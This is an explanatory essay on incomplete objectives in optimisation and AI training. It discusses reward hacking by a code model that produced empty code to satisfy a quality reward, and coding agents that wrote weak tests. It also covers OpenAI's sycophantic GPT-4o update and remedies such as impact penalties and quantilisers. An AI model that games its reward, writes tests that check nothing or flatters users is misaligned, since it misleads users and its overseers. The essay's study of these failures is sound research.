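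The two problems can occur together. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that researchers rewarded only for code quality. Because the reward did not require the code to do anything, the model produced empty code or comments, in which the checking tool found no faults. A study of security had a similar result, since an empty program is always secure.

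### A firm that asked for twice the output

The evidence so far suggests that people who rely on tests will get code they cannot use, but one company pushed hard to raise a simple measure without any obvious collapse in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set developers the target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

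By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened before the target. Some of this increase would have happened without AI, and a more cautious estimate of the effect of using AI tools is 1.46 times. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were *reverts*, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly.

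He and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have made pull requests shorter, but their median length rose from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, so developers were not padding the count with routine chores. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These findings are good evidence that the increase reflected real activity, but they do not measure the value of the added code.

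The merge rate is weaker evidence of quality because reviewing changed at the same time. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the average developer's monthly output suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment barely changed, from about 8 to 9, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from about 2 to 14.

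A steady or falling revert rate can hide a growing number of problems. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by 40% while all pull requests rose by 80%, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth. Reverts also show only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Nobody reverts a working function because its documentation is poor, and the problem may appear only when a new employee has to modify the function two years later.

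He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and maintainability, and so can rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, since it had many new code repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools. The study had no equivalent of the inspectors in the Fujian factory experiment, who measured quality directly by checking every product.

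Studies of open-source software give more reasons not to treat a merge as proof of quality. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of speed or another aspect of performance, and most of the tests in merged changes also passed on the old, slow code.

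*All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that 80.2% of 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents contained weak checks or no explicit ones. Such a test may run a function and pass as long as the function does not crash. Pull requests with strong checks were more likely to be merged, after adjustment for size, type of task and other factors, so reviewers may have noticed some of the difference.

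The direct evidence on maintainability is mixed. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, by He and other co-workers, in which open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up briefly but ended up with more complex code. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and co-workers, in which developers extended code that others had written with AI and found it no harder to work with than ordinary code. The choice of measure can decide the result, as *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports for studies of how long agents' code lasts before somebody replaces it.

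Like the tools they study, researchers often neglect qualities they are not trying to improve. Only 15 of 124 studies covered by *Beyond Passing Tests* measured any quality other than the one they aimed to improve. None of the security studies in its main comparison reported whether the safer code was readable or fast.

### The update that users liked

Human approval can also be a misleading target. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

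OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

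A modest change in the weights of a reward can make training favour flattery over frankness. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward and the main signal the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, so training would favour it even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

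Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Comfort was likewise a requirement in the brief for Starck's chair, but it was not measured.

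OpenAI had to choose between the good metrics and the testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

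GPT-4o's sycophancy was closer to an omission than to the cheating that METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who presses thumbs-up after a flattering answer probably does like it, so the rating is accurate on that point, but it does not record whether the advice was sound or how the user will feel about it a month later. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

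The only detailed account comes from OpenAI, which did not publish the evaluation scores, the number of testers who had doubts, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. The testers clearly noticed something that the metrics did not show, but without knowing how often such warnings were false alarms, it is hard to judge how much weight they deserve. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, which may sometimes delay a harmless update.

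## Correcting an incomplete objective

OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch relies on people noticing a problem at the end. Other remedies act before or during the search, and differ mainly in how much the user has to know beforehand. Some need a measure of the missing requirement, while others need only a record of acceptable behaviour.

### Limits, weights and trade-off curves

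A user who can measure a missing requirement can add it as a constraint, as engineers do with buckling and damage, or add it to the objective with a weight. Suppose a furniture maker is choosing among three chairs, and a panel of sitters has scored each chair's discomfort from 0 to 10.

| Chair | Mass (kg) | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Padded | 8 | 2 |

Each of these chairs is *efficient*, meaning that no other available chair is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Engineers call the results of all the efficient designs the *Pareto front*.

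A weighted sum turns the two quantities into one score:

*w* × mass + (1 − *w*) × discomfort

The lowest score wins, and *w* is a number from 0 to 1. The middle chair scores 5.5 whatever *w* is. The light chair scores 8 − 6*w* and the padded one 2 + 6*w*. Those two scores average 5, so one of them is always 5 or less. So no value of *w* will select the middle chair, even though a buyer who could put up with a discomfort of 6 would want it. The maker can select it with a constraint, by asking for the lightest chair with a discomfort of at most 6. The light chair then fails, and the middle one is 2.5 kg lighter than the padded one.

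De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, set out which designs each method can reach. A weighted sum with every weight above zero always produces an efficient design. The reverse needs a further condition. If the front is *convex*, which roughly means that it bulges towards the ideal of no mass and no discomfort, some choice of weights will find any given efficient design. The seat and backrest in the earlier example had a convex front, so each possible split of the material would result from some weight on leaning back. The front for the three chairs is not convex, because the middle chair lies on the wrong side of a straight line between the other two.

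A constraint can produce any efficient design if the limit is set correctly, but the user has to choose the limit without seeing the Pareto front. If the maker limits discomfort to 1, no chair qualifies. If the limit is 9, the program returns the same light chair it would return with no limit.

De Weer and colleagues favour a third method, which Pascoletti and Serafini devised. The user sets a target *a*ᵢ for each quantity and a rate *r*ᵢ at which to relax it, and the program finds the smallest *t* for which some design satisfies

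*f*ᵢ ≤ *a*ᵢ + *t r*ᵢ for every quantity *i*

where *f*ᵢ is the design's value for that quantity. Suppose the maker asks for 2 kg and a discomfort of 2, relaxing both equally. The light and padded chairs need *t* = 6 and the middle one needs only 3.5, so it wins. Unrealistic targets do no harm, because *t* can grow until some design qualifies.

De Weer and colleagues found that fronts in topology optimisation can be non-convex or discontinuous. Researchers have often reported smooth, convex fronts, for which the weakness of weighted sums would be mostly theoretical. The experiments paired goals including volume, compliance, maximum stress and stiffness under vibration. Each general layout of bars has its own trade-off curve, and the overall front combines the best parts of these curves. Where one layout takes over from another, the front can stop being convex or jump. Weighted sums and constraints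 then produced clusters of similar designs with gaps between them, depending on the shape of the front, while the Pascoletti-Serafini method worked well.

Developers who train language models on several rewards usually add them up too. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) warns that fixed weights miss the parts of a trade-off front that curve inward, and *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) warns that simple sums can favour some objectives and neglect others. *CRAFT* (2026), which tunes language model prompts, avoids the problem by searching for a whole front of trade-offs between task score and prompt length.

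*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a test suite for reinforcement learning with several objectives, compared alternatives to the weighted sum. The most reliable alternative on badly dented fronts was a smoothed version of a rule that judges each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. With equal weights, this rule would also choose the middle chair. A learning system does not have the ideal result at the start, so the researchers used a running estimate.

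The weakness matters less if only averages count. Equal numbers of light and padded chairs would average 5 kg in mass and 5 in discomfort, which beats the middle chair on both. A language model could likewise alternate between two styles of answer and do well on average. However, each buyer gets only one chair, and a mixture of flattering and harsh answers gives no user a balanced one.

All these methods need a measurement for every requirement, and none protects a requirement that nobody listed. They also produce more compromises than people can absorb. If a program optimises one objective for each combination of ten levels of the others, it produces 10 designs for two objectives, 100 for three and 10,000 for five. In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Peter Bentley (2023), a computer scientist and visiting professor at Autodesk, warns that researchers work hard to cover the range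 of compromises evenly and then assume that a designer will "just" look through the results.

### Choosing among finished designs

A person who picks from finished designs only needs to recognise beauty, without having a formula for it. Starck chose among 13 families of chairs this way.

Saadi and Yang had called for controlled experiments on how generative tools affect designers' work, and one followed at MIT. *Generative Design Tools* (Saadi, 2024) reports that 34 participants each completed two design tasks, one with a generative design tool and one without. Both tasks had the same quantitative and qualitative objectives. According to Brehm (2023), the participants were MIT students with experience of ordinary computer-aided design, and about half had also used generative tools.

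The designs made *without* the generative tool did better on the quantitative objectives, by a statistically significant margin. Saadi calls this counterintuitive, since quantitative goals are the ones that such software accepts. The designs made with the tool varied more in appearance and covered a wider range of combinations of quantitative and qualitative objectives. Participants said they could concentrate on the qualitative goals because they had delegated the quantitative one to the software.

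The students handed over the measurable part of the job, yet that part came out worse. Inexperience may explain some of the gap, because about half of them were new to generative tools. The journal version, *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024), emphasises the variety and the lighter mental load, and its abstract leaves out the lower performance. Variety is also different from beauty. A firm that compares the work of 34 people can benefit from a wide range of designs, but a single designer with one unusual chair may not.

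Two people who work on software for architects disagree about whether anyone can use so many options. Daniel Davis (2020), a former director of research at the office company WeWork (and not Autodesk's Mark Davis), attacked the sales pitch that an algorithm would produce thousands of designs and the architect would simply pick the best. He compared the job to marking 100 student essays, which can take more effort than writing one. Comparing 100 buildings properly would be harder still, especially if many were nearly identical. Filtering out the bad ones by their scores would leave fewer to compare, but the user would again be judging buildings by whatever is easy to calculate.

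Bill Allen, whose company carries out such studies for architects, agreed in EvolveLAB's *Is Generative Design Doomed to Fail?* that options are hard to compare by eye, but said that charts of their scores can reveal a clear winner. He added that the measurable quantity is sometimes the important one. For example, a hospital may care a great deal about how far nurses walk to reach patients. He recommended using the software for narrow problems like this and letting designers override its answers.

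A designer can use Allen's charts to find a clear winner only on quantities that somebody has scored, so the charts do not address Davis's point about everything else. But Davis's argument is weaker if good designs are common. Suppose one design in 20 is comfortable and a designer needs ten minutes to judge each. A random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including a comfortable one, and judging the sample takes about ten hours. If only one design in 1,000 is comfortable, the same chance requires about 3,000 designs and 500 hours. The designer then needs a filter, but one that keeps the lightest chairs may discard the comfortable ones, because padding adds weight.

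The two positions have since moved closer together. In a 2023 epilogue, Davis no longer considers generative design doomed, and notes that the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures at a time instead of hundreds. Bentley likewise recommends offering a few options that all work, or a few controls that a designer can adjust without producing anything unusable. He describes an artist who wanted blood cells for an installation and was offered an evolutionary program that could generate any shape. When she heard that she might have to look at hundreds or thousands of shapes, she made the cells out of clay.

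Bentley also advises researchers to look at the designs as well as the scores, because the top-scoring design quite often exploits a loophole. This catches visible faults, but a picture does not show that a slender steel leg will buckle under 1.3 kg or how a seat feels after an hour. People who select designs this way can therefore protect only the requirements that they can perceive and remember to check.

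### Changing the objective along the way

A user who sees the results going wrong can change the objective instead of choosing at the end. To analyse this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model of an optimiser with several attributes and one shared resource. At regular intervals, the user looks at the current state and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. In this extension, they also assume that the utility and the resource limit are smooth functions with no increasing returns.

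Before adding any revision, they considered an optimiser that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Its objective is the true utility with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the objective is an equal gain for the user, and over-optimisation cannot happen.

The protection can also prevent improvement. In the earlier example of the recommendation website, ad revenue and engagement quality started at 1, variety and community well-being started at 7, and the four squares could add up to at most 100. Holding variety and community well-being at 7 uses up 98 of the 100, and the best use of the remaining 2 is to leave ad revenue and engagement quality at 1 each. The utility therefore stays at 16, which is better than the 14.1 that unrestricted optimisation reaches but well below the possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave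 alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

Revising the objective can give better results if the user always rewards the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility gained by spending a little more of the shared resource on it. On the website, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*), which is 0.5 at level 1 and about 0.07 at level 7. Ad revenue and engagement were therefore the right two attributes to reward at the start. The designers' mistake was to keep rewarding them after all four attributes had reached 5 and the sensitivities were equal.

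Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the most sensitive attributes always helps, at least for small changes, if the optimiser is *efficient*. In their model, an efficient optimiser makes no needless changes, and lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this allows a gain in a rewarded one. The user can combine many such small improvements by revising the objective between them, as long as the optimiser moves slowly compared with the time between revisions.

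Suppose the website's user last checked when ad revenue and engagement were both at 4.9. If both have reached 5.1 by the next check, utility is still almost exactly 20, and the user can stop or redirect the optimiser. If the optimiser is fast enough to raise both to 7 by then, variety and well-being have fallen to 1, and utility is back at its starting value of 16. OpenAI had a similar timing problem with its update to GPT-4o, because it took several days to notice the flattery and restore the old version.

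Without the assumption of efficiency, no interval between checks is short enough to protect the user, because an optimiser could make an exchange wasteful enough to leave the user worse off before the next check. For example, it could raise ad revenue by 0.01 while lowering well-being by 100, and its score would still improve. Switching the optimiser off immediately therefore gives the best guaranteed result, a gain of zero.

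This worst case is extreme, but milder waste is common. If a topology optimisation program returns the ugliest of several almost equally stiff designs, the user gets a worse-looking design for almost no gain in stiffness. A revision guarantee based on efficiency does not cover that loss.

Combining revision with protection gives the strongest result. At each step, the user rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds all the others fixed. On the website, the first step could trade well-being against ad revenue, which brings both to 5 and raises the utility from 16 to 18. The next trades variety against engagement and reaches 20, the best possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best state for the user. But the first step requires a measure of community well-being, which was the hardest attribute to measure. The user also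 has to know how much every attribute matters to choose which two to reward.

A program can also make some revisions automatically. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes changing the weights of a language model's rewards during training, so that the model can reach compromises that fixed weights miss. Reweighting still leaves out any requirement that has no reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that every interactive remedy depends on the user still being able to intervene, so the system must not hinder changes to its objective.

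### Reading the objective as evidence

In all the remedies so far, the optimiser follows the stated objective until somebody changes it. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which a robot treats the objective as evidence of what its designer wanted. The designer wrote the objective with certain situations in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they would want in situations they never considered.

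In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer's map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so the objective does not account for lava. The robot then has to cross terrain that includes lava. If it follows the objective literally, it may drive straight through the lava, because the objective includes no penalty for doing so.

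Inverse reward design uses Bayes' rule:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective) × P(true objective)

The last term is how likely each possible true objective seemed beforehand. The middle term reflects the assumption that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the environment they have in mind. It is proportional to *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is the true reward the robot would earn there by following the stated objective, and β measures how reliably designers choose well.

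An example with invented numbers shows what this achieves. Each step loses the robot 1 point, and a short cut across one square of lava saves 6 steps. The robot's program initially assigns a 5% chance that lava would destroy the robot, a loss of 100 points. The designer's map had no lava, so the stated objective would have worked equally well there whether lava was harmless or deadly. The objective therefore provides no evidence about whether lava is dangerous, and the chance stays at 5%.

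The robot may still cross, because the average loss from crossing is 5, less than the 6 it saves. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added cautious planning, in which the robot judges each route by its worst outcome under any of the plausible true objectives. For crossing, that outcome is a loss of 100, so the robot goes round.

The method can fail when the designer overlooks something familiar. Suppose the map did show the lava short cut, and the designer had only two objectives to choose from, one that ignores lava and one that makes the robot avoid it. With β = 0.05, the designer would choose the objective that ignores lava about 0.9% of the time if lava was deadly, and 57% of the time if it was harmless. If the designer had simply forgotten about lava, the program would still treat the omission as evidence that lava is safe, and would lower its estimate of the chance that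 lava is dangerous from 5% to about 0.08%.

Many omissions in this field concern familiar requirements. Everyone who commissions a chair knows that people will sit on it, so a program using inverse reward design might take a brief that omits comfort as evidence that comfort does not matter. The method is better suited to changes of setting, such as moving a chair designed for a dry room out into the rain.

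The program also has to distinguish lava from familiar terrain, and its caution can rule out good options. A robot that avoids everything new will also avoid a harmless bridge, and similarly cautious design software might reject a better plastic because the original brief did not mention it.

### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty needs no theory of what the designer meant. It makes the optimiser pay for changing the world:

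maximise (stated objective) − λ × (distance from a baseline)

The number λ sets how heavily change is penalised. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a version that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017, in which the baseline is how the world would probably have turned out if the AI system had never existed. Other researchers have tried to learn the penalty from demonstrations of acceptable behaviour.

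In the earlier example with two attributes, the outcome depends heavily on λ. The user values *a* + *b*, the objective rewards only *a*, and both attributes draw on the same limited supply of material. At the start, *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.49, so the user's utility is −0.51. Suppose the objective now subtracts λ for each unit by which the program lowers *b*.

| Price of change (λ) | Final *a* | Final *b* | True utility |
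|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −1.70 | −1.11 |
| 0 | approaches 0.69 | falls without limit | falls without limit |

At the start, the program gains about 4.4 units of *a* for each unit of *b* it gives up. This rate falls as the program continues, and the program stops when the rate equals λ, so it doesn't move at all if λ is above 4.4. If λ is below about 0.23, the user ends up worse off than at the start. Between those values the user gains, so λ can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still be useful.

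A penalty weight of 1 gives the perfect result because the user values *b* exactly as much as *a*. But a user who knew that could have put *b* in the objective. A penalty is most useful for attributes that nobody has thought of, and no single weight will suit them all. A weight high enough to preserve a chair's padding may be far too high for its colour, which can change without harming anyone.

The choice of baseline also causes difficulties. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues compared several kinds of penalty in small simulated worlds. In one, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, an intact vase counts as an impact, because the vase would have broken. The robot can collect its reward and then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

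A penalty on changes also discourages good changes as much as bad ones, unless somebody can tell the program which are which. This is a serious problem when people want a large change. An architect who asks for a new school wants it to differ from the existing one, but a penalty on all differences would discourage the program from moving the old corridors.

### Settling for less than the best score

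Another way to limit damage is to search less hard. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, which starts from a *base distribution*, a collection of mostly acceptable options and the frequency of each. For a chair, the options might be designs that competent furniture designers have drawn. The quantiliser ranks the options by the stated objective, keeps the best fraction *q* (the best tenth if *q* = 0.1), and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original frequency.

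Those chairs probably include many comfortable ones, because people who draw chairs expect somebody to sit on them. The quantiliser can therefore preserve some comfort even if nobody has measured or mentioned it.

It also comes with a guarantee. Discarding everything outside the top fraction and scaling up the rest makes any option at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *c* is any kind of cost that is never negative, then

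expected cost with the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

This limit holds for every such harm, including those nobody has thought of. If one chair in 10,000 in the base distribution would collapse, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking such a chair. An ordinary optimiser has no such limit, and will pick a collapsing chair every time if that chair is the lightest.

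The example of rare large errors in the earlier section on scores shows the trade-off. There, a measure was exact for 199 candidates in 200, and the other one was a bad candidate (quality −2) with an enormous score. Choosing the best of 1,000 gave an expected quality of −1.97. A quantiliser that draws on the same candidates gives these results:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of picking a faulty candidate | Expected quality |
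|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 0.5% | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 0.005 | 100% | −2.0 |

The user gives up the very best candidates. With a perfect measure, the user would have found one with a quality of 3.24 among 1,000, and the quantiliser reaches about half of that. *q* is also as hard to choose as the weight of an impact penalty. In the table, keeping the top 5% works best, but keeping the top 0.5% is worse than choosing at random. To set *q* well, the user has to know roughly how common the faulty candidates are.

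Laidlaw and colleagues' formula for the true gain guaranteed by a correlated proxy supports the same advice. The guarantee depends on χ², their measure of how far behaviour has moved from the base policy, which is at most 1/*q* − 1 for a quantiliser. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. Keeping the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. Keeping the top hundredth raises the proxy by 2.67 standard deviations but guarantees no true gain.

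Developers already use a close relative of the quantiliser, best-of-*n* sampling. It makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the best of 10 has the same limit on expected harm as a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1. Aouad and colleagues looked for the best *n*, but they treated another model's scores as the truth, so they did not test whether a moderate *n* protects qualities that neither model measures.

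The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If most existing chairs are uncomfortable, the quantiliser will choose uncomfortable ones too. Dividing by *q* can also turn a small risk in the original collection into a large one. The quantiliser cannot invent anything that the base distribution lacks. Joris Laarman's Bone Chair resembles few earlier chairs, so a quantiliser trained on ordinary furniture would have been very unlikely to produce it.

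Long sequences of decisions weaken the limit further. Suppose a system makes five choices in a row with *q* = 0.1, and only one combination of choices causes harm. Each choice can be ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the harmful combination can be 100,000 times as likely. A quantiliser that selects a whole sequence at once keeps the original limit of ten. But it needs a base distribution of complete sequences, and good examples of a whole building project or a year's work on a program are much harder to collect than drawings of chairs.
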